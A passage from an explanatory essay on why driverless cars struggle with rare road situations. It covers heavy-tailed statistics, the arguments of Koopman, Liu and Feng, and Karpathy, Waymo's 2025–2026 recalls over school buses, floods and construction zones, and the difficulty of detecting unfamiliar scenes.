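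*Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) proves both results for balls thrown at random into an infinite row of boxes. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives the second while trying to explain why the errors of machine-learning systems shrink so slowly as their data grow. It analyses a very simple learner that memorises every example and fails on any kind it has not seen.

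| | a = 2 | a = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the share of new encounters with 100 times the data | 10-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Data needed for a tenfold fall | 100 times as much | 100,000 times as much |
| Kinds seen with 100 times the data | 10 times as many | 40 times as many |

With a = 1.25, if a fleet increased its collection of oddities fortyfold, the share of encounters that were new would fall only to 40 per cent of its earlier value. The list would also never run out, whatever the mileage. Hutter shows that even if frequencies fell exponentially with rank, a much thinner tail, the share of new encounters would fall only in inverse proportion to the amount of data.

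### Estimating what a fleet has not yet seen

Nobody has a list of every kind of road situation, but a fleet's operator can use its records to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate of that chance is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the records, divided by the total number of observations. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's.

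This works because any one entry in the records would have been new to a fleet that had seen all the others only if its kind appears exactly once. The proportion of such entries therefore measures how often the latest observation would have been new. *Unknown Examples & Machine Learning Model Generalization* (2018) explains the intuition using species: someone who keeps finding the same ones has probably found most of them, but many species seen only once suggest that there are more to find.

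In the example with 100,000 equally rare kinds, a record of 10,000 encounters would contain about 9,050 kinds seen once. Dividing 9,050 by 10,000 gives about 90 per cent, which is the right answer, and the calculation doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist.

The estimate holds only if the next observation comes from the same conditions as the earlier ones, so records from Phoenix can't show how many new situations a car would meet in Boston. A car also can't record an unusual situation that it failed to detect.

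Deciding what counts as one kind of situation is harder. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) applied Good–Turing reasoning to machine-learning data, though the data came from body-worn motion sensors, not cars. They sorted one public dataset into 14 activities, then split these into 44 states by sensor tilt, and into 78 by intensity of movement. Each split left more of the data in states with few examples. With a still finer division, about 95 per cent of the data fell in states with fewer than five examples.

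They found the same 95 per cent in the diagnosis codes of 275 hospital admissions, and take the match as evidence that the problem is general. This is weak evidence, because any small dataset will look thinly covered if divided finely enough. Their calculation also gives no weight to states they never saw, so the 95 per cent measures how scarce examples are, not how often new states appear.

How many driving situations count as rare depends on how narrowly each kind is defined. Every fleet has seen "a pedestrian", but if kinds are as specific as "a pedestrian in a costume carrying a ladder at dusk", nearly every encounter is new. For driving, it is useful to separate situations only where the car should act differently or is likely to perform differently. Counting every unusual detail as a new kind makes the tail look longer than it is for that purpose.

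### The ceiling, the curse and the march

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) used two imaginary cars to show how a heavy tail can defeat road testing. Each car has an unsafe surprise once in a million miles, and each drives a billion test miles. One car has 100 possible surprises, each occurring once in 100 million miles. Its engineers see each about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. The other has 100,000 possible surprises, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. Its engineers see only 1 per cent of them, and after they fix those, the car goes 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of a million.

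Koopman calls this limit the heavy tail safety ceiling. In his post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he concluded that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing. The argument assumes that each repair fixes only the kind of failure that prompted it, and that the risk is spread over an enormous number of kinds of failure. Koopman was careful about the second assumption and put a question mark after the words "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide.

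By 2026 Koopman was more confident, writing that there are, "for practical purposes, an infinite number of edge cases" and that companies have accepted that they can't catch them all. He thinks they need to catch enough for people to accept the remaining risk, and that this is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. He also drops the assumption that a repair works, which had favoured the developers. He cites a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

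But his new definition of an edge case weakens the argument. He counts anything under-represented in the training data, and adds that any mistake by a car without faulty equipment is by definition an edge case. Repeated failures at ordinary junctions would then count as edge cases too, so a run of failures can't be evidence that the tail is heavy.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that dangerous moments are so scarce that a neural network can hardly learn from them, and that the shape of the tail is "not essential" to this difficulty. A network learns through many small adjustments, each based on an average over a batch of examples. If ordinary driving carries no information about emergencies, it adds random noise to that average without moving it in a useful direction. Liu and Feng prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if one example in a million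 is dangerous, averaging over all the examples gives at least a million times the variance of an average that keeps only the dangerous examples' contributions.

They describe this as exponential growth with rarity, but only because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale. An event that is half as common has twice the relative variance. They also assume that dangerous and ordinary examples produce adjustments of similar size, which is most plausible at the start of training. Even without the theorem, the imbalance is a practical problem, because ordinary examples can outnumber dangerous ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for rebalancing data usually cope with ratios below a thousand to one. The problem also gets worse as cars improve, since a car with half as many dangerous moments supplies half as many examples of them.

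*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) extends this reasoning to robots and medical devices. It distinguishes the scarcity of informative events from the number of variables needed to describe the surroundings, and notes that rare cases are also hard to identify reliably in the data.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, has a rule of thumb that each additional "nine" of reliability takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90 per cent of the time has its first nine, and one that works 99 per cent of the time has its second. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that an early Waymo had given him a perfect ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, and that he had thought the product was close. He calls the work that followed a "march of nines", and estimates that his team got through two or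 three in his five years at Tesla.

He doesn't say what the percentages measure, and the failure rate per mile depends on that. If they are the share of ten-mile trips that succeed, five nines would mean one failed trip in every million miles.

Karpathy's rule is more optimistic than Koopman's ceiling. If the work were only collecting miles, a heavy tail would make each nine harder to reach than the last. With a = 2, cutting new situations tenfold takes 100 times the data, and the next tenfold cut takes another hundredfold increase. Each nine can stay equally hard to reach only if engineers keep finding ways to learn more from each mile, or if the fleet grows so fast that each hundredfold increase takes no longer than the one before. Both have happened to some extent, but neither is guaranteed to continue.

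The three arguments differ if the list of dangers turns out to be short. Koopman's ceiling would disappear, as it does for his car with 100 surprises. Liu and Feng's curse of rarity would remain, because the few examples of each danger would still be scattered among billions of ordinary moments. Karpathy's march of nines would also remain, since it requires only that failures be serious enough to make 99 per cent reliability inadequate.

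They also suggest spending money on different things. Koopman wants cars that can tell when they face something unfamiliar. Liu and Feng want better reasoning, more defensive driving, and more data on rare events. Developers can generate some of that data. Karpathy expects a lot more of the same engineering.

### Why a growing fleet meets more surprises

A company can improve every car it runs and still have more incidents each month. Suppose its daily mileage and its total experience both grow tenfold. With a = 2, new situations become about a third as frequent per mile, but the fleet drives ten times as far, so it encounters about three times as many of them a day. With a = 1.25, it encounters about six times as many. If the company puts the extra cars on the road before it has learned anything more, it encounters ten times as many.

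In *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Matthew Squair (2018) concluded from Koopman's argument that if surprises have a heavy tail, a large increase in the number of vehicles will reveal very rare events. A fleet that drives 100,000 miles a day meets a once-in-100-million-mile event about every three years, while a fleet that drives 10 million miles a day meets one every ten days.

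The rate per mile matters most to a passenger, and in this example it has improved. The total matters to the remote staff who have to answer the cars' requests, and to the city whose streets are blocked. News coverage also rises with the total, so the number of embarrassing videos can grow whether the cars are becoming safer or more dangerous. Finding out which requires a comparison with the miles driven.

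The formula assumes that the frequencies stay fixed, but they change when a fleet expands into a new city. Koopman lists local peculiarities, including chairs that residents put out to reserve parking spaces and the "Pittsburgh Left", in which a driver turning left goes ahead of oncoming traffic as the light changes. These are everyday events in one place and almost unknown elsewhere, so a fleet that moves there has to learn them even if it already drives well in Phoenix.

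A growing fleet doesn't meet more new situations under every assumption. In the example with 100,000 equally rare kinds of situation, a fleet that had already driven a billion miles would meet almost nothing new, however large it became. Even with a heavy tail, a fleet that stopped growing would meet fewer new situations each year.

### Coping with something for the first time

The calculations so far give how often a car meets something new, not how often it fails. The two rates are the same for Hutter's memorising learner, but a driver who has never seen a sofa in the road can still steer round it. Pal and colleagues account for this difference with a simple formula, in which a system's overall accuracy is its accuracy on familiar situations times the share of situations that are familiar, plus its accuracy on unfamiliar situations times the share that are unfamiliar.

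The fleet with 100 million miles behind it meets a new kind of situation every 2,700 miles. If its cars handle 99 out of 100 new situations safely, they fail once in 270,000 miles, and if they handle 999 out of 1,000, they fail once in 2.7 million miles. Making new situations ten times rarer would reduce failures by the same factor, but with a = 1.25 that would take 100,000 times the data. A developer facing a heavy tail can therefore gain much more from better generalisation than from more miles.

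Liu and Feng point out that people learn to drive in less than 100 hours, which is evidence that such generalisation is possible. They hope that models trained on language and images can supply some of the same background knowledge. Patel went further, suggesting to Karpathy that self-driving took a decade largely because developers had to build basic perception and common sense, which newer models already have. On this view, a car would no longer need special training data to handle someone waving traffic down a different road. Karpathy agreed that the newer models generalise more, but said they were still fallible and had many gaps.

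Generalising may also leave some of the heavy tail in place. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) analyses a learner that picks up the reusable rules behind its data instead of memorising whole examples. A few rules can produce a vast number of combinations, so this learner has far less to learn. But if the frequencies of the rules themselves have a heavy tail, its errors on a classification task eventually fall at the same rate as those of a learner that memorises kinds of example with the same tail. Similarly, a car that understands cones, workers and signs separately can handle new arrangements of them, but not a kind of sign it doesn't know.

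In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) tested how well driving software generalises to construction zones. They turned dashcam videos from 17 American cities into simulations and kept 2,201 in which the human driver's path scored more than 90 out of 100. They then tested five planners, the parts of the software that choose the car's path. Each planner received the exact positions of everything around the car, so none could fail because a camera had missed a cone. The planners had been trained or tuned on ordinary driving, not on these construction zones.

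The three planners that relied purely on learning scored between 18 and 33. A planner built on hand-written rules scored 53, and a hybrid of learning and rules scored 57.5. These are research systems, and a company's software may do better, but the results are evidence against the idea that training a planner on a lot of normal driving is enough for it to handle roadworks.

The rule-based planner's results are also relevant to a more hopeful argument, that many different surprises call for the same cautious response. The planner drove very conservatively and collided in only about 2 per cent of the scenes, whereas one of the learned planners collided in about half. But it often failed to make the lane changes needed to get through, and in 27 per cent of the scenes it strayed outside the lanes the human driver had used.

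Koopman describes seeing a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle, and slowing down because something looked wrong. Only then did he notice that the dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he couldn't see. His caution led him to react correctly before he understood the situation. Slowing down would have been equally suitable for a loose horse or a mattress, so a car needs far fewer responses than there are kinds of unexpected situations.

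A self-driving car has to notice that something is odd before it can slow down in response, and Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in these cases. Slowing down is also the wrong response in some places, such as on a railway crossing. A car that stops for everything unfamiliar may be safe, but it would be impractical for everyday travel.

Most new situations are harmless even if a car misreads them, so counting new kinds overstates the danger. But the few that can kill may be among the rarest. Koopman compares them to lottery jackpots. A million Powerball tickets will probably include no grand prize, so someone who learned about the lottery only from those tickets would miss its most important outcome. Pal and colleagues account for severity by weighting each state by the harm an error could cause, though someone still has to supply the weights.

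### What driving data show about the tail

Only counting can settle how heavy the tail of driving is, and the published counts are limited. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Waymo team searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs for 11 rare types of scenario, including flocks of birds crossing the road and motorcycles out of control. Together these made up 0.03 per cent of the data. This confirms that such events are scarce, but it covers only types that someone had thought to look for, and a single total cannot show how quickly frequencies fall from one type to the next.

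*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) comes closer to measuring coverage. It sorts short segments of test drives into classes by their features and compares the classes observed with all those the scheme allows. With one coarse set of features, 12,233 segments were enough to cover every class. With a finer set, the drives covered only 48 per cent of the possible classes. Of the 175 classes observed, the three most common appeared about 11,000 times each, while 160 others together accounted for fewer than 29,000 segments. When the analysis used every feature at once, 3,702 classes never appeared.

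That is the lopsided pattern one would expect from a long tail, though it again depends heavily on how situations are divided into kinds. Some of the missing combinations may hardly ever occur on a real road, and many may need no special handling, so the pattern doesn't show that a car will meet thousands of situations it isn't prepared for.

A company with long records could do better. Gnedin and colleagues prove that, with a heavy tail, the proportion of observed kinds of situation that have appeared exactly once settles at 1/a as the fleet drives more miles. That would be a half for a = 2 and four fifths for a = 1.25. With 100,000 equally rare kinds, the proportion would keep falling, from 95 per cent after 10 million miles to 58 per cent after 100 million and less than 0.1 per cent after a billion.

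At 10 million miles, therefore, a finite list of surprises can look just like an endless one. The two become easy to tell apart only if the company defines each kind of surprise the same way and repeats the count as its mileage grows. Neither the Waymo figure nor the scenario classes include repeated counts like this.

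## What driverless cars have got wrong, and whether it was rare

Waymo filed six recalls with the American government between May 2025 and November 2026. An ordinary driver would have known what to do in most of the situations that led to them. If driverless cars fail at school buses and roadworks, which people drive past all the time, a shortage of rare examples may not be their main problem.

### Four ways a situation can be new

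A car may meet an object unlike anything in its training. Koopman, for example, has seen stop signs at naval air stations where road traffic gives way to fighter jets. A familiar object can also look different than it did in training. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

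Road conditions can also be new to a system. If developers trained it only on dry days and wet days, it may treat a road that is still damp after rain as completely dry or completely wet. A frozen or flooded road is unlike anything in its training.

Familiar things can also combine in a new way, as with Koopman's fixed and hand-held stop signs. To tell them apart, a car could look for bright work clothing, a pole resting on the road, or construction nearby, or it could check a map of permanent signs. None of these is reliable, since the construction may be round a corner and the map may be wrong. A school crossing guard's stop paddle causes similar trouble, because drivers must obey it when the guard holds it out but should ignore it when it hangs at the guard's side.

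In the fourth kind of edge case, two rules or goals conflict. The car may recognise everything in the scene and still do the wrong thing because its software prioritises the wrong rule. Brooks faced this kind of conflict on his blocked street in Cambridge, where every way out was illegal.

Koopman defines an edge case as something the training data lacked, and he says "it does not matter whether a person thinks a situation is rare". High-visibility vests are common, but they are an edge case for a car whose developers kept it away from construction zones during training. He objects to companies calling an embarrassing incident an edge case to suggest that it hardly matters.

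His definition separates two claims that are easy to confuse. A company that excuses a failure as an edge case usually means that the situation is rare on the road. An engineer may mean only that the car had too little practice with it. The second claim can be true of something that happens on every street, and it is a reason to criticise the company's preparation rather than excuse the failure.

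### Six recalls

A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Waymo owns its cars, so it can carry out a recall by sending them new software or by changing where they may drive, and it has often done so before filing the report. The reports contain Waymo's own account of what went wrong.

| First filed | Cars | Fault |
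|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers at low speed |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Moving off while a school bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes on faster roads |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering motorway construction zones at speed |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed motorway lanes |
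| November 2026 | 4,488 | Responding wrongly where an officer directs traffic by hand |

The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* counts the June recall as the company's sixth, so Waymo had issued two recalls before the first one in the table.

The gates and chains were ordinary objects. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Waymo recalls 1,200 self-driving cars after collisions, says fix already in place* reports that NHTSA began investigating Waymo's cars in May 2024 and that Waymo sent out a fix late that year. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers cars with software older than the 7 November 2024 release, so the formal recall came six months after the fix.

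### School buses

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the lights are off and the arm is folded back. Waymo's cars were stopping or slowing, then driving on too soon. The company explains the problem clearly in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo had designed its software to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, which is sensible when a bus is trying to pull out. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

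In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and continued past a school bus whose stop arm was still out. Waymo's engineers traced the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November they installed new software that no longer prioritized getting out of the way over waiting for the bus. By then the cars had received 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault. Waymo reported no collisions and said the sensors and software for detecting people kept working while a car passed a bus.

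This was a conflict between two rules, and the car had enough information to follow the right one. Waymo also introduced the fault itself. The rule about priority vehicles was already in the software, but according to the company it caused this behaviour only after the August release. The calculations about the long tail assume that a fleet keeps what it has learned. Here an update meant to improve the cars caused an error they had not been making before.

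Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to fix the problem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling these encounters. The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo had said the updates were in place. In one, according to the district's letter in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, a car drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

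Some of the November incidents may have happened while Waymo was still installing the update, but that can't explain the incidents with Austin school buses on 12 and 14 January 2026, two months after the installation finished. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, is examining those January incidents. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, gives the district's total as 24 violations by mid-January. Waymo had tested its software with the district's buses in December.

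NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026, covering 2,895 cars, to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the repair. Opening an inquiry does not establish that the remedy was inadequate, and the problem may have eased since. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026). That is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that time, and a car gets a citation only if someone records the violation and the authorities act on it.

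### Flooded lanes

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. The water was too deep to cross. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. A car that enters such water can go out of control.

Koopman uses flooding as an example of something that may lie far outside a system's training data, but this car did detect the danger. It slowed down, but in front of deep water a car also has to stop.

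Waymo changed the fleet's operating domain on the same day, using weather controls and altered maps to keep cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. This was an interim remedy, and NHTSA wrote to the company on 11 May asking for the final one.

The interim remedy probably made the cars safer, but it did not test whether they had become better at stopping for water, because the cars seldom meet a flood on a fast road if the restrictions work. If a storm floods a road that Waymo thought was safe, the cars may make the same mistake again.

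### Construction zones in the spring

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo had driven on California's motorways for years before it offered public rides on them in November 2025. Construction zones became a serious problem the following spring. On 11 April, a car in Phoenix drove past a sign for a closed ramp and into a construction zone, and there were five more such entries on 19 April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes these zones as "pre-planned", which makes them an easier case than a crew turning up without notice. Waymo says the cars did not recognise the signs.

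The company restricted motorway driving until it had measures in place to make the cars better at detecting and responding to closures. Then on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and into an active construction zone. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, told The Washington Times (2026) that his car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged.

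Waymo said that in the May entries the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the motorway, or both. The second reason resembles the school-bus fault. A car trying to keep clear of merging traffic may treat a gap between two cones as a way out. To stay out of a closed lane, it would need to rank entering the lane as worse than the hazard it was avoiding, even when the lane looks empty.

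After the May entries, Waymo restricted motorway driving again, and on 8 June it decided on a recall. On 16 June it began installing new software meant to recognise construction zones better and give them more weight against other hazards. The software also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in such a zone, and improved its response to emergency vehicles there. Alongside the software, Waymo used better information about planned roadworks and gave remote assistants more scope to help a car that had entered a zone.

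All the driverless cars had the update by 29 June. Motorway driving resumed on 25 June according to the recall report, but in late July according to press reports. Both dates could be right if Waymo resumed motorway driving in stages and offered it to the public later.

### Closed lanes again, and California's order

Waymo's cars made the same kind of mistake again in the autumn, entering closed motorway lanes in eight recorded incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall report quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that a crew had closed with cones on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

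The next day a Waymo on Highway 280 in San Francisco came up behind a traffic break, in which police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them, for example while a crew clears debris. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the Waymo tried to overtake and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

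California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways from 11 November. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, where people and equipment are present. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the DMV also considered the traffic break, and that the new incidents happened despite restrictions and corrective action after the May incidents. The order stands until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work.

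When the DMV announced the order on 17 November, Waymo said it had also restricted motorway driving in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance. It planned to keep testing on motorways with a trained specialist in the car. Two days later it filed the recall for closed lanes, along with another for hand signals. At the end of November, Waymo had no permanent fix for closed lanes. In the interim it reduced the cars' operating domain, as it had for the floods, this time by excluding all motorways.

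Waymo responded to the criticism by saying that the events behind the closed-lane recall had caused no collisions or injuries. This matters because a car that enters a closed lane may still detect workers and brake for them. But eleven events are too few to show that the mistake is harmless. If one entry in ten led to a collision, there would still be about a 31 per cent chance of eleven entries without one. "Getting lucky doesn't scale," Koopman said of near misses before these incidents.

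The company also described the recalls as standard steps in refining its technology. A responsible operator should find, report and repair faults. But Waymo had taken corrective steps after the entries in April, again in June and again on 6 November, and each time more cars drove into closed lanes, the last time within three days of the update.

### An officer whom the car could no longer see

The second November recall, which followed a collision, concerned junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped, so the car seems to have recognised the signal but not kept following it once the officer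 was out of sight. Waymo finished installing a fix on 6 November, too recently to know whether it will keep the fault from recurring.

Human drivers rarely lose track of an instruction when something blocks their view. If a van passes between a driver and a police officer with a raised hand, the driver assumes the officer is still there and still wants the traffic to wait. A car's software needs some way to remember an instruction and decide when it has lapsed. Deciding when it has lapsed is harder, because an officer may leave without telling anyone and the car can't wait for ever.

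A well-documented Cruise failure was almost the reverse. On 23 March 2023, one of the company's driverless cars ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco at about 10 miles per hour. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, explained that the car had at first seen both halves of the bus, but the rear half hid the front as the bus pulled out. The car kept predicting where the front would go and expected the rear to follow, so it braked too late when the rear half, which it could see, stopped.

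The Waymo seems to have given too little weight to a person it could no longer see, while the Cruise car gave too much weight to something hidden from it. A simple rule about how much weight to give hidden objects could therefore correct one car's error and make the other's worse. Cruise changed its software within two days and recalled 300 cars.

The bus crash also fits the description of a rare combination better than most of Waymo's failures do. Articulated buses are common in San Francisco, and Cruise's cars regularly drove near them. The fault showed up only when one half of a bus hid the other at the wrong moment, and Cruise found no other collision with the same cause. The repair appears to have worked, but Cruise took its driverless cars off the road seven months later, so there was little time to confirm it.

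### Were these situations rare?

Most of these situations were not rare for human drivers. School buses stop on ordinary streets every school day. Regular motorway drivers see lanes closed with cones, and any city has gates and chains. An officer directing traffic is less common, but familiar to anyone who has left a big football match. Floods are uncommon in most places, although a driver in a city with heavy storms may meet one every year.

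The traffic break comes closest to what most people mean by an edge case. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, recalls being confused by his first one after moving to California. He slowed down and stayed behind the police car, because an officer swerving with the lights on probably didn't want to be passed. He didn't need to know what the manoeuvre was called or to have seen it before, and slowing down for police lights would have been enough for the Waymo too.

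According to Claims Journal, Waymo attributed the closed-lane recall to "unusual circumstances". Eleven incidents in forty days make that hard to accept if it means that the company could not have expected them. It may be true if it means that failures were rare, because a car can handle a common situation correctly thousands of times for each failure. The recall reports do not include the number of school buses or closed lanes that the cars passed correctly, so nobody outside the company can work out how reliable the cars were.

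Waymo's board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall. If people do it more often per encounter than Waymo's cars do, the cars could be an improvement even with the fault. That would be a good argument about safety, but meeting a school bus still wouldn't be a rare edge case.

The thirteen construction-zone entries in the spring happened on only three dates, with seven on a single day in the Bay Area. If each had depended on an independent, unlucky combination of details, they would probably have been more spread out. More likely, something about a particular site caused one car after another to make the same mistake. Waymo could therefore argue that its cars met only a few difficult sites rather than thirteen unrelated problems.

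But a cluster of failures also shows that the company was slow to act on the first one. If the seven cars on 18 May entered at the same place, a prompt warning after the first could have kept the other six out. Someone, or some monitoring software, would have had to notice that a Waymo was driving on the wrong side of the cones and close that stretch of road to the rest of the fleet. The cars would not have needed better training or more rare examples.

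A defender of the long-tail explanation can still say that "construction zone" is too broad a category. Crews use different signs, leave different gaps between cones and close lanes at awkward places, so two zones may have little in common as driving problems. The same might be true of school buses, which can stop at a junction, on a hill or behind another vehicle. On this view, the cars can handle the common versions and are failing on the unusual ones.

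This is plausible, particularly for motorways. Waymo had offered public rides on them for only a few months when the April incidents happened, and its cars may have had little experience of night-time closures. But the explanation can fit any failure if the categories are narrow enough. It would be more convincing if the incidents after a repair differed from those before it in ways that affect the car. Wilkins's account of the November incidents, in which cars entered lanes closed with cones, sounds much like Waymo's account of those in May.

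NHTSA's new inquiry may show more clearly whether Waymo's school bus errors were edge cases. If the later incidents came from the same conflict between waiting for the bus and clearing its path, Waymo's repair was inadequate. If they instead had several unrelated causes, each triggered by an unusual scene, they would be evidence that a common situation can contain many rare problems.

In two of the best-explained failures, more examples of the object might not have helped. The car at the flood had detected the water, and the cars at the school buses were already stopping or had stopped. In both cases the cars chose the wrong one of two responses, which an engineer could correct by changing the priorities, without collecting more pictures.

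Conflicts between rules can also have a long tail. A car with 50 rules has 1,225 pairs of rules that might conflict, and some conflicts will involve three or more. Many pairs will apply together only in strange circumstances, like those on Brooks's street. But the conflict that caused the school-bus recall arose in an everyday encounter, and often enough for Waymo's engineers to notice an increase within weeks. Testing each new release on enough ordinary school-bus stops could have exposed it.

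Koopman's definition would still make all of these edge cases. It focuses on the developer's preparation, but it fits the school-bus fault awkwardly, because Waymo traced that fault to a change in prediction and a badly ranked rule. Koopman also suspects that retraining fails because companies now use end-to-end learning, in which one large network learns to turn sensor data into driving. Engineers can find it hard to work out which examples would correct a fault in such a system. Waymo's account of the original fault doesn't closely match this description, because it includes a distinct feature for priority vehicles that engineers could adjust. The incidents after the repair might have a different cause.

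The recalls weaken the claim that rarity is the main obstacle, if rarity means how seldom something happens on the road. Lane closures are fairly common, so the developers of a car that has trouble with them have plenty of examples. They need to use those examples well, rank the car's goals correctly, and check that each update preserves the car's existing abilities. Driving another hundred million miles to find unusual events would do little to help with any of these tasks.

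The failures fit more easily with Liu and Feng's argument that dangerous moments are scarce. School buses are common, but a child rarely steps out just as a car pulls away. A fleet can therefore pass many buses illegally without a collision and still have very few examples of the moment that matters most.

Recalls are also a biased sample of mistakes. A mistake that cars repeat in front of school-bus cameras and police officers is much more likely to lead to an investigation than one that happens once on an empty street. The flood recall followed a single event, but Waymo recognised that the fault could affect the whole fleet. Recalls are therefore good evidence that driverless cars still fail in common situations, but they can't reliably show how many rare situations also cause failures.

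## What the car does when it reaches its limit

A driverless car that reaches the limit of its abilities should detect the problem, slow down or stop, and request help. A remote assistant looks at the scene and responds, and the car either drives on or waits for someone to collect it. Waymo's recalled cars failed early in this sequence. The car at the flood detected the water but didn't stop, and some of the cars at the motorway closures apparently never detected the roadworks.

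The steps can overlap, since a car may send a question while it is still driving. But if the car doesn't detect a problem, the later steps never begin.

### Confident and wrong

Some limits are easy to monitor. A car can compare its position with a map of the approved area, check the weather forecast, and test its own sensors and brakes. These checks fail when their information is wrong or late, for example when a downpour hits one district or a crew closes a lane that the map shows as open.

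Noticing an unfamiliar scene is harder. Engineers call such a scene out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the system's training data. No sensor measures unfamiliarity, so the software has to infer it, and a learned system's own confidence is an unreliable indicator.

A typical image classifier gives each of its labels a score and converts the scores into percentages. Each label's percentage is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the total for all the labels. Suppose a classifier's only labels are road sign, pedestrian and vehicle, and the camera shows a child in a yellow raincoat. The training data contained plenty of yellow signs but no yellow coats, so the scores are 5 for a sign, 1 for a pedestrian and 0 for a vehicle. The classifier therefore labels the child a road sign with 98 per cent confidence. Koopman describes a system that classifies anything yellow as a road sign.

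The percentages have to add up to 100, so they show which known label fits best, but not whether any of them fits. A more unusual image can even make the classifier more confident. If a very bright coat doubled all three scores, the classifier's confidence in the road sign would rise to 99.96 per cent.

Developers therefore try to measure unfamiliarity separately. They can train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. The networks usually agree about familiar scenes, so disagreement suggests that a scene is unfamiliar. But if the training data didn't include a yellow coat, the networks may all make the same mistake.

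Another method measures how far a new scene is from the training examples, using the network's internal numerical representation of each scene. A frozen road may be far from anything in a training set of dry and wet days. Koopman's damp road is harder to detect because it falls between the dry and wet examples. The road worker holding a stop sign may be even harder to detect, since a person, a pole and a sign are all familiar.

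A car can also compare its predictions with what happens next. If it was tracking a pedestrian who then vanishes in open space, its picture of the scene is wrong, even if each image looks ordinary. But this method finds an error only after the error has begun to have effects.

Every detector also needs a threshold for raising the alarm, and rare events make it hard to choose one. Suppose a car passes through ten scenes a mile, and one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar. A detector that catches 95 per cent of the unfamiliar scenes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the ordinary ones would raise about 100 false alarms for every real one, or one every ten miles. Waymo (2026) reported in February that it averaged four million miles and 400,000 rides a week, so this would be about one false alarm per ride. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more unfamiliar scenes.

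Koopman considers the problem far from solved. A detector's high score on a fixed set of test images is only weak evidence against his view, because the set includes only oddities that someone thought of. The number of requests for help is also inconclusive, since a car doesn't request help with a problem it has missed.

### When stopping is the hazard

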